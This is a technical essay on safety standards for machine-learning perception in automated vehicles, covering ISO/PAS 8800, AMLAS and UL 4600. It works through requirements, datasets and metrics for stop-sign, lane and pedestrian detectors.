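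Mickle and Nelson also say that developers may need to specify how many samples they require for training or verification. Developers should consider defaced stop signs and other deliberate attacks on perception, they add, although cybersecurity itself is outside the document's scope. They also note that privacy law can have side effects, for example if a company blurs faces in its training images and the car then meets people whose faces are not blurred. Annex D adds twelve safety-related properties, including robustness, predictability and shifts in the data over time. Some, such as maintainability, concern the organisation and its processes rather than the network.

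Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the hands-off function, starting from the requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensing to stay within its ODD. For robustness, they require that accuracy fall by no more than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. For reliability, they require that at least 99% of classifications of "inside" or "outside" the ODD be correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours. They also derive from a safety analysis that the system must compute a confidence score at least five times a second and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80.

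The paper presents these figures as a proof of concept and does not derive them from an accident rate. The limit on false classifications also makes the 99% accuracy figure redundant, unless a long run of wrong outputs counts as a single false classification. At five classifications a second, ten hours of driving produce 180,000 classifications. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, while the limit on false classifications allows one. Checking traceability alone would not reveal this problem, because both figures trace to the same property and the same parent requirement.

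### Choosing an architecture and a way to train

Clause 10 requires developers to justify why the kind of AI they chose can meet the requirements. They also choose architectural and development measures, and argue that the combination is effective. Annex G lists options, according to the contents list of a draft that ISO prepared in August 2024. Architectural measures include redundancy, and training measures include data augmentation and confidence calibration. Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing images to the training data. Confidence calibration adjusts a network's scores so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it scores at 80% are correct. The annex is informative, so developers can choose other measures.

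One measure outside the network is a "safety cage", a simpler monitor without AI that can override the network's output. Skoglund and colleagues apply it to a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that might lead to overheating. They warn that some of the safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can intervene for every type of network failure.

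That condition is much harder to meet for an object list. Engineers can write down a battery's physical limits, but no simple rule can detect that a pedestrian is missing from the list. A radar check for obstacles ahead can catch some misses, though radar has insufficiencies of its own. The detector will therefore usually keep some of the safety requirements.

Developers must also examine the differences between the computers used to train the network and the one in the car. Engineers often compress a network to run fast enough on a vehicle's chip, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. After compression, a detector that passed its tests in the data centre may miss a faint silhouette on the road.

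### A life cycle for the data

Clause 11 applies much of the discipline of software engineering to datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the dataset life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800. A team writes requirements for the dataset, designs it, and implements it by collecting and labelling data. The team then verifies that the dataset meets the requirements, validates that it suits its purpose, and maintains it as conditions change. If a requirement for the network changes, the team should be able to find every dataset requirement that depends on it.

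The team also carries out a safety analysis of the dataset during the requirements, design and implementation stages. It looks for dataset insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in safety-related properties of the data. The paper lists nine such properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car has to drive at night. Training and test sets lack independence if they contain neighbouring frames of the same video.

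Test data that is not independent of the training data can distort results considerably. The paper cites research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data share locations. In that research, separating the data by location significantly reduced the measured performance of systems that draw road maps from sensor data. A team that overlooks this overlap may accept a network that has partly memorised the streets it is tested on.

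Analysts examine the data with the same methods used to search for triggering conditions. In a guide-word analysis, "no" might yield "no pedestrians at night". A fault tree works backwards from a missed pedestrian to a lack of examples, while an FMEA works forwards from a labelling error to its effect on the car. The team has to specify a countermeasure for each dataset insufficiency that could violate an AI safety requirement. Mickle and Nelson add that the analysis should supply metrics to judge whether the countermeasures work.

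How much this achieves depends on the dataset requirements. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails because annotators labelled only 9,500. The check catches the missing labels, but it would also pass 10,000 perfectly labelled images of one sunny street. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that the number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper doesn't show how.

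Another example limits the pedestrian samples to people who are at most 70% hidden. The tests confirm that an image at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. No test of the dataset can show whether a car would be safe if it learned nothing from people who are 80% hidden, because that depends on the vehicle.

### Testing the component and the system

Verification under clause 12 checks whether the AI system meets its AI safety requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements from the vehicle level hold after engineers integrate the AI system into the vehicle. A detector could pass verification with a low miss rate per image and fail validation because its misses cluster in the last seconds before a crossing.

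According to Hawkins, developers must test the components that can run alone, then the integrated AI system. Every component test needs a pass/fail criterion. The tests must also support confidence that the network has no unintended functions or properties, which is demanding because the network learned its behavior from data.

Developers derive component tests with an appropriate mix of methods from the software part of ISO 26262. One method divides inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that should produce the same behaviour, so that a few tests can represent each class. This works well for a function that treats all speeds from 0 to 30 km/h alike. For a network, a class such as "adult pedestrian, dry road, daylight" covers millions of different images, and the network may detect the person in one and miss them in the next. Testers therefore need to sample many images from each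 class and report a detection rate.

Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding testing methods designed for AI. Testers can disturb the input with noise, use the network's own calculations to search for inputs that mislead it, or concentrate on regions where errors seem more likely. Virtual tests can supply rare situations, but engineers first have to validate the process that generates the images and compare its output with real data.

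Formal methods have a small place among these options. They prove mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. The headings under clause 12 cover component tests, virtual and physical tests, performance evaluation and validation, but do not mention formal verification. The only formal tool in Hawkins's road-sign example is DeepCert, which other researchers developed for image classifiers. It examines how far conditions such as haze can worsen before a network fails.

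A proof of this kind might show that a network gives a certain image the same label at every level of simulated haze up to a limit. We can state this property without defining a stop sign, because it only compares the network's outputs with each other. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that the label is right. It also covers only the chosen image and model of haze. Hawkins reports a test result, the average precision over a set of images at increasing levels of haze, which doesn't prove anything about a new image.

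Skoglund and colleagues go further and write that, for most types of AI, developers cannot use formal methods to determine whether the model meets its safety requirements. That is too sweeping for requirements that concern a few numbers with known limits, as in some controllers, but about right for camera perception, mainly because nobody can state "detect every pedestrian" as a property of pixels. An assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 can include a proof of robustness, but the claim that the detector is good enough will rest on tests and analysis.

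### Reporting what the network cannot do

A project can continue even if its network falls short. Developers must report to the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements or meets them only in part of the input space. They record the known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur.

For the city car that detected pedestrians at only 25 metres in low sun, such a report would give the distance and the lighting. The vehicle team could then lower the car's speed, as in that example. This change may create new requirements for the detector, in which case the developers return to clause 9. Clause 14 extends this exchange to insufficiencies that appear after release.

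This feedback is among the most useful demands in the document because it lets a team admit that a requirement is out of reach. It works only for weaknesses the team has found, so a report that lists low sun and heavy rain doesn't cover a kind of clothing that nobody tested.

### What counts as evidence

Clause 8 includes a section on categories of evidence, but the free preview shows only its heading. The work products that Hawkins lists give a good idea of what an argument can use. They include the definition of the input space, the AI safety requirements, the known insufficiencies, safety analyses of the datasets, and reports on verification and validation. Clause 15 also covers whether developers can trust the software they used to train the network. An argument can therefore draw on test results, analyses, design decisions and records of how the team worked. The trade outlet All About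 Industries concludes from the document that no single metric or final test report can establish AI safety.

The August 2024 draft of ISO's example argument also provides for "assurance claim points", where the team explains why it trusts an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. For instance, a low miss rate in testing supports a claim about performance on the road only if the test images resemble what the car will encounter. The team would have to defend that assumption separately.

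Clause 8 also has a section on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, but again only its heading is freely available. Mickle and Nelson's example for clause 9 shows how the two can be combined. The original requirement is that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. They explain in their slides that this probability may be impossible to compute because the input space is so complex. The refined requirement is therefore that the network produce no such double miss in 10⁸ hours of driving (the slides print "108", presumably a lost superscript) and that the team show sufficient diversity among the pedestrians.

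A detector just within the original limit would produce about 100 double misses in 10⁸ hours, so it would almost certainly fail the refined test. That test would also take 1,000 cars, driving day and night, more than eleven years. Few teams could complete it before release, so most would have to rely heavily on the argument about diversity. Diversity matters even with enough driving, because a fleet can collect a vast number of hours and still encounter very few people in wheelchairs at night. But "sufficient diversity" has no unit, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a team has achieved it.

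### Who breaks down the risk?

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares several standards and rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. It also concludes that the standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks, because those limitations are so varied.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (SIFAD) describes how BMW developed and validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. It criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that the vehicle's acceptance criterion has already been converted into error rates for the AI component, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to SIFAD, neither of those two standards adequately explains how to do this for a system whose driver is not watching.

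The problem is easier with an attentive driver. SIFAD gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that may fail once in 1,000 hours, because the driver can usually correct gentle steering errors. Engineers can demonstrate that rate in field tests of the whole car. Without such a driver, the vehicle has to meet a much stricter limit, and engineers have to divide that limit among the sensors, networks and control components.

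Even for the simpler hands-off function, Abbaspour and colleagues do not calculate how often a false classification would lead to an undesired event, such as a collision or an unsafe exit from the ODD. They suggest a vehicle-level target of at most one such event per million kilometres. Their network is allowed one false classification in ten hours, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. That limit meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. The fraction depends on how often drivers accept the offer on the wrong road, what the car does there and whether they intervene in time. Abbaspour and colleagues propose to measure the resulting risk in tests and to tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

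SIFAD can be answered by pointing to the division of labour in ISO/PAS 8800. ISO had good reason to place hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope, because a tolerable miss rate depends on the car's speed, its brakes, its other sensors and the planner, none of which the detector team controls. If the vehicle team sets a rate that the detector team cannot meet, the detector team can say so and the two can negotiate.

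This reply settles who should do the calculation, but not how, so SIFAD's criticism then applies to ISO 21448 instead. Methods such as MoSAFE, which worked backwards from a crash to a dangerous number of missed frames, can fill part of the gap for particular scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace their requirements to the vehicle level, so an assessor can find out where a figure came from, but tracing it won't justify a figure that the vehicle team chose without a calculation.

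## What do the requirements look like for one detector?

Hawkins's use case, which the British standards body BSI published in January 2025, follows a stop-sign detector from requirements on the car to a test in simulated fog. It covers one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, so its figures are examples rather than recommended limits. They still show how much can get lost when engineers translate a requirement on the car into one on the network.

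The detector works on one camera frame at a time. It draws a box around each sign it finds and assigns the sign a type. The car builds the object list by combining these results over many frames and with data from other sensors.

The stop-sign example also appears in the literature on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, the requirements on the network, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template of claims with blanks for the project's requirements, assumptions and evidence. In the stop-sign example, the hardest of these claims to support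 is that the requirements on the network are a valid development of the requirements on the component.

### Three requirements on the component

The derivation starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs it expects to meet gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The engineers then consider the frame rate, the number of detections the planner needs and the distance the car needs to stop. Hawkins describes these steps without working through the numbers, and arrives at three requirements:

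- The component must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one, with a probability of 99% per frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Hawkins's wording of the second requirement is ambiguous and could seem to allow false detections in up to 99% of frames. In their AMLAS article, Paterson and colleagues state clearly that the probability of a false detection must be below 1% in each frame.

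### Scattered misses and missing signs

Hawkins gives no speed or frame rate, so the values here for both are illustrative. Suppose the car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and its camera records ten frames a second. The car covers the last 80 metres in 5.3 seconds, so the sign is in range for about 53 frames. A detector that only just meets the 95% requirement misses two or three of them on average.

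As with the missed frames in the MoSAFE example, these misses hardly matter if they are scattered at random but can be dangerous if they cluster. A detector that sees 19 of every 20 signs in all frames, and the twentieth in none, also has a per-frame detection rate of 95%. If a car with this detector meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it will drive past 25 of them.

Late detection can affect even more signs. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 37.5 metres to stop. Suppose the detector misses certain signs until the car is 30 metres away. It then misses each of these signs for 50 of the 80 metres, or 62.5% of the frames, so up to 8% of all signs can be detected this late without the overall rate falling below 95%. The car would reach 40 of the 500 signs still travelling at about 31 km/h.

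The AMLAS article applies the requirement to "any stop sign", which might mean that the 95% has to hold for each sign separately. That would rule out both of these detectors. However, the team would then have to test each sign separately, and the use case goes on to use a metric that pools detections from all images.

How much the misses cluster depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a safety argument that connects errors in single frames to crashes. In one example, a car waiting to turn left misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If precipitation causes the errors, the paper treats each frame's error as independent of the next. If the vehicle's reflective surface causes them, the error recurs in every frame. Similarly, a faded stop sign stays faded for the whole approach. The formula that converts a rate per frame into a rate per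 encounter therefore has to change with the conditions.

Simulations support the same point. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) studied a car following another vehicle and found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash. A requirement can use such figures directly only if it limits runs of misses rather than their average rate.

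False detections raise the same problem. At ten frames a second, the camera records 36,000 frames an hour, and almost none of them contain a stop sign. A false-detection rate of 1% then means about 360 false detections an hour. If these are independent and the planner reacts only to three in a row, the car brakes for a phantom sign about once in 28 hours. If they instead come from red advertising boards that the network mistakes for stop signs for five seconds at a time, the car brakes for a phantom sign about seven times an hour.

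### One score for three requirements

Developers can't train a network on "95% of frames within 80 metres" directly, so the team translates the three requirements into a standard detector metric that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it reports. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which a box counts as a report. Lowering that threshold finds more signs but usually produces more false reports. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall, counting precision as zero at levels the detector never reaches. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over several classes of object, so for stop signs alone the two are equal.

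A box also has to be in the right place to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means the boxes are identical.

Hawkins requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs and describes it as a weighted assessment of all three component requirements. He says the team must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies each requirement. The use case does not include that calculation, and simple examples suggest that the mAP threshold alone would not be enough to show this.

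A detector that finds 90% of signs with no false reports, and never finds the other 10%, would have an average precision of 0.90. It would therefore pass, although the component requirement is detection in 95% of frames.

A stop-sign detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, depends on how many test frames contain no sign. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and reports a false sign in 1% of frames without one. If half the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 99%. On a drive with ten stop signs an hour, only about 530 of each hour's 36,000 frames contain one, and its precision falls to 59%. An mAP of 0.90 is therefore a poor measure of phantom braking unless the requirement also fixes the share of test frames that contain a sign.

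Position is harder still, because IoU compares areas in the image while the requirement is in metres. Suppose a sign appears 10 pixels wide and high at 75 metres, and the car estimates distance from apparent size. A predicted box of 9 by 9 pixels inside the true one has an IoU of 0.81 but puts the sign at 83 metres, an error of about 8 metres. At 7.5 metres, the sign is 100 pixels wide and a 90-pixel box has the same IoU, but the error is only 0.8 metres, so no single IoU threshold corresponds to 1.2 metres at every distance.

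Hawkins asks the team to calculate distances from the images and show that an IoU which violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would show that every failure of the test involves an unacceptable distance error. For safety, the team needs to know the converse, that every unacceptable distance error makes the detector fail the test. A detector could pass Hawkins's check and still place distant signs 8 metres off.

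The AMLAS article acknowledges that a single value can rarely define safe performance and that developers must consider several metrics. The obvious remedy is to keep three limits, on how many signs the detector reports in time for the car to stop, how many phantom signs it reports per hour, and how far off its positions are at each distance. Developers would then test the detector against all three at the score threshold the car will use.

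### What the data requirements leave open

Another requirement applies the mAP of 0.90 to a range of conditions. Rain and fog vary from none to high, glare comes from several angles, and light may be normal, bright or dark. The sign may be up to half hidden and may have minor or severe damage. The listed values allow 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in thick fog, may rarely occur. If the team pools the results across combinations, a detector can pass even if it fails completely in a rare one.

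The team next derives five requirements for the data. The right-hand column below adds what each one would still allow.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | The team uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the camera's height and angle match |
| All signs in the images occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and the team removes signs that the UK does not use | British signs that are missing from the German images |
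| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators draw the boxes, and the team checks a random sample | Boxes that are much too large |
| Each sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings and discards surplus speed-limit signs | Telling the merged signs apart |
| Samples cover every viable combination of conditions | The team adds synthetic fog, rain and glare, partly with generative AI | Whether the network reacts to synthetic weather as it does to real weather |

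The loose boxes affect whether the detector meets the position requirement. If annotators draw boxes 10% too wide, the network learns to do the same, and the car will underestimate its distance from signs.

The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. Hawkins doesn't name it, but these figures match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues compiled from about ten hours of daytime video (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). Its 51,840 images show only about 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each. An average class therefore has about 1,200 images of 40 signs, which is fewer images than there are combinations of conditions.

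If this is the dataset, it also can't teach a network to find signs in a street, only to tell them apart, because each image is a small cut-out around one sign. Since every image contains a sign, the team could not use the set to measure false detections on a road without signs. The same institute, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, offers whole scenes in *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, but only 900.

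Repeated images also affect testing. Stallkamp and colleagues put all images of a physical sign in the same subset to keep training and test data independent. Hawkins's team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests, but the use case mentions no similar rule.

### Haze up to 0.5

The team uses DeepCert to test how well the chosen network copes with fog. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel *x* with a uniform haze colour *C*:

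*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

The image is unchanged at *ε* = 0 and a single solid colour at *ε* = 1. Hawkins reports that the chosen model's mAP stays at 0.90 or above up to *ε* = 0.5.

This figure should not count as a measurement of a working stop-sign detector. The AMLAS article calls a plot with the same limit an "illustrative example". The published DeepCert experiments on traffic signs used classifiers for seven speed limits, with 32-by-32-pixel images, and measured accuracy rather than mAP. One of their networks is labelled 3B, as is the model in the use case.

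DeepCert can also produce formal proofs, but in the traffic-sign experiments Paterson and colleagues used them only on their two smallest networks, with 30 images. The proofs gave the same limits as the tests for all 30, but this agreement is not guaranteed for other images.

Another of their results shows that a flat robustness curve doesn't always mean the networks are robust. For one speed limit, accuracy hardly fell as the haze thickened because the networks defaulted to that class when given a completely blank image.

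The aim of the use case is to show that the detector is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. That would require comparing it with human drivers and translating *ε* into real fog. In a common model, contrast fades exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign 80 metres away, *ε* = 0.5 then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, *ε* is about 0.9 at that distance and does not fall to 0.5 until the car is 23 metres from the sign, but a car at 15 m/s would need 37.5 metres to stop. Hawkins mentions restricting the car to a certain level of fog as one possible response to a poor result.

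### Counting the errors that matter to the planner

Even with a well-chosen test set, mAP has another weakness, because every missed object lowers the score equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes labelling each object by how necessary it is to perceive it.

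Kaul and colleagues measure perception errors by the braking they would require or cause. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it. For a phantom object, they calculate the total speed the car would lose by braking for it while the phantom lasts. They applied these metrics to three perception systems on two public datasets, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

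The new metrics can reverse the ranking of two systems. On the nuScenes dataset, the CenterPoint system produced about 40,200 phantom cars, compared with 36,200 for AB3DMOT. But CenterPoint's phantoms would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, mainly because they did not last as long.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) addresses the problem with position by separating safe from unsafe misses and measuring the distance between the corners of the predicted and true boxes instead of the boxes' overlap. A limit of 1.2 metres is much easier to express as a corner distance than through IoU.

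All such metrics depend on a judgement of what is relevant. The collision check that Kaul and colleagues use ignores lanes and maps, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. They recommend their metrics for finding failures worth investigating, not for safety certification. *EPSM* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) each propose a safety score for perception and state that it does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

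A metric based on collisions with the missed object would also fail for stop signs. The car is not going to hit the sign and doesn't need to brake to avoid it, so missing it would count as harmless. The danger comes from traffic on the other road, so the metric would have to include the rule that the sign imposes.

Salay and colleagues offer a more direct route. Like MoSAFE, their method starts from the pattern of errors that can cause a crash in a given scenario. They then multiply three probabilities:

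P(crash | scenario, pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

The sum of the results for all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios the analysis missed, gives a limit on the crash rate due to perception. For the stop sign, the pattern could be that the sign is still missing from the object list 37.5 metres before the junction. The detector team would count how often that happens in each kind of weather and light. The requirement would then concern missed signs again, as it did at the start of Hawkins's derivation. How many approaches the team would need to observe is a separate statistical problem.

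### A lane detector with a more detailed derivation

AMLAS explains what developers should demonstrate, but in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) find that AMLAS gives no detailed guidance on how to write or trace the requirements. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap for a network that detects lane markings so that a car can stay centred in its lane on an American highway.

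The first requirement is that the car's probability of leaving its safe area be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The requirement derived from it is that the error in the car's estimated sideways position not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The format for component requirements includes the operating context, the metric and its limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence. Because it includes the number of frames, it covers errors in consecutive frames, which the stop-sign requirements left out. Separate requirements for the network set an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and a limit on position error.

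The calculation shows how much depends on correlation. The probability of 143 wrong frames in a row has to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, a network that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet this limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead assume that errors make further errors more likely, with an "amplification factor" of 1.05, and conclude that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong. The following equation reproduces their result, with *p* as the initial error rate:

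*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Raising the factor from 1.05 to 1.10 would lower the limit from 2.7% to 0.1%. The study gives no measurement to support 1.05, so the limit rests largely on an assumption. The equation is also invalid for long runs, because its terms are probabilities but exceed 1 after about 75 frames. Capping them at 1 would raise the limit to about 24%.

The final requirements do not enforce the 2.7% limit. That limit corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on 0.889 after considering validation results and the system's other safeguards, without publishing a calculation. The limits on recall and precision are slightly stricter, but if every frame contains a lane marking, a network could meet all three limits with errors in about 9% of frames, more than three times the rate that the study's own model permits.

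The position limit contains a smaller mistake. It requires a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² would mean a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the perception requirement allows.

To account for changing conditions, the study divides the ODD into "partial operational domains", such as a highway in sun and the same highway in rain, and specifies the network's requirements for each. This could prevent good results in sunshine from hiding poor ones in rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the method for defining these domains to later work, along with the confidence values, the full derivations and the data requirements.

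## What must a UL 4600 safety case argue about perception?

Hawkins required an mAP of 0.90 from the stop-sign detector, and Shahbeigi and colleagues settled on an accuracy of 0.889 for lane markings. UL 4600 contains no such figures. A developer following it must argue that the chosen figures, together with everything else that safety depends on, make the vehicle's risk acceptable, and an assessor judges that argument. For perception, the argument must start with the categories the network uses to classify its inputs, which is earlier than the derivation of either figure started.

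### No pass mark and no prescribed process

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, he explained that it standardises only the safety case, not the vehicle. Underwriters Laboratories sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and it leaves the design process to the developer, so a car may drive without lidar, for instance. The standard also requires no minimum test mileage, according to UL (2023), a testing company separate from the standards body. The developer must argue that analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests were together robust enough, and must do so again for every software update.

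Fratrik and Nneji (2020), from the company that helped develop the standard, restate the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case as three questions: what "safe" means, why the team thinks the vehicle is safe, and where the data are. The argument explains why test results support a claim, for example because the test streets resemble those in the ODD and the team calculated the stopping distance correctly. Without that explanation, an assessor could not tell whether the team had run the right tests.

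Each clause of the standard states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which must be considered in the safety case. The standard grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. They range from lightning striking a moving car to strips of black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt, which a camera can barely distinguish from the road.

According to the scope clause of the third edition (UL, 2023), the developer has to consider all the prompt elements and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. The car doesn't have to cope with every item on these lists. The developer can also leave out topics that do not apply, as Koopman notes in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. For example, a cargo vehicle without seats needs no argument about how passengers get out.

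A developer can also exclude a difficulty from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a car that is not supposed to drive in snow can still meet an unforecast snow shower mid-trip. The developer might argue that the car can then stop in its lane, and show that snow is so rare in the area that the danger from occasional stops is acceptable.

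The development team and an independent assessor both assess the safety case, and the second edition changed how they divide the work. Koopman, author of *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explained in 2021 that under the first edition the team assessed the technical content, while the independent assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable. In March 2022 he reported that the independent assessor now also examines the technical content. The team's part is now called "self-assessment" instead of "self-audit".

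The assessor has to be independent of the development team but can work for the same company. The developer gets no certificate for conforming and doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents, so other road users may never learn which argument the assessor accepted.

### What the clauses on perception cover

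*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), which surveys how engineers test object lists, gives the most detailed public account of these clauses. It examines the voting version of 13 December 2019, which Underwriters Laboratories released for personal use. The catalogue entry for that version (UL, 2019) describes the vast majority of its content as identical to the first edition. The table combines the review's account with the changes that UL lists for the second edition and the scope of the third.

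| Version | Place | What the safety case has to address |
|---|---|---|
| Voting version, December 2019 | Sections 8.3 to 8.5 | Detailed claims about sensing, perception and machine learning |
| Voting version, December 2019 | Section 8.4.1 | Acceptable performance of perception, supported at least by false negative and false positive rates |
| Second edition, March 2022 | Section 8 | Revised requirements for sensors and for object tracking |
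| Third edition, March 2023 | Scope | Wrong or misleading sensor data, biased training and test data, and changes in the types and behaviour of objects |

A false negative is an object that perception misses, and a false positive is a ghost object. Developers must support the claim in 8.4.1 with at least the rates of these two errors, and they can add other relevant metrics. The two rates cover only errors about whether an object exists, which is one of the three kinds of error that Hoss and colleagues distinguish. The other two are errors in an object's state, such as too low a speed, and errors in its class, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. A system could score perfectly on both required rates while reporting every pedestrian at half their actual speed, so a sound safety case needs more than these two rates.

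The planner relies on the tracker's estimates of speed and direction to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. If the detector classifies the same person as a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next, a tracker that opens a new record for each class loses the person's movement history, and the planner has to predict their path from scratch. A claim about tracking therefore has to cover changes of class as well as gaps between detections.

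*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes several criteria for training data that ISO/PAS 8800 also lists, such as representativeness and traceability. It suggests labelling groups of unusual cases by the hazard they relate to, so that an assessor can find them, but not using those labels in training. If a new kind of object appears on the roads, developers should add it to the data and retrain the network.

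UL 4600 also covers some very unfamiliar surroundings. In one example, a car has to park in a farm field among cows and randomly placed hay bales, with no lane markings and nobody to direct it. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, and injured people are calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The developer can exclude such places from the ODD but must do so explicitly in the safety case, because the standard covers unstructured environments by default.

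### The categories themselves need an argument

The testing company UL describes the central task as arguing credibly that the car will detect and classify the relevant objects within its ODD. This requires separate arguments that the categories cover the relevant objects and that the system maps its sensor data to the right category. A network whose only categories are cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no category for a horse. If it misses a pedestrian under an umbrella, it has the right category but has failed to map the sensor data to it.

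A team working under ISO 21448 could also discover that its categories omit horses, usually by asking what might make the car fail to brake or by meeting a horse during a test drive. It would then record an insufficiency of specification. A UL 4600 case includes the claim that the categories are good enough, so the developer has to justify them from the start, and an assessor can ask for the reasons before anyone has met a horse or thought of a hazard involving one. This doesn't tell the developer anything new about what is on the roads, but it makes an unexamined list of categories a visible gap in the argument.

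The choice of categories also affects the error rates. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, 20 of them in wheelchairs, and a detector misses all 20 plus 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 0.7%. If annotators labelled the wheelchair users as "other", those 20 misses are not counted, and the miss rate for pedestrians is 0.5%. An assessor who checks only the false negative rate could accept either figure.

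Developers can check coverage by comparing the network's categories with an ontology of the ODD, the kind of structured vocabulary that analysts also use to search for triggering conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers ontologies a sound basis for judging whether tests are complete, but finds that earlier approaches do not fully account for the statistical nature of AI systems. It therefore adds probabilities to the ontology. Without them, an entry for "wheelchair user" shows that the category was considered, but not how often the car will meet wheelchair users or how often the network will recognise them.

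### A wheelchair and a dinosaur costume

*Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) explains that a car has to classify an obstacle to predict its behavior, because pedestrians, unlike bushes, tend to walk into the road. Its list of things to consider includes injured and ability-impaired people, parades, funeral processions and farm animals.

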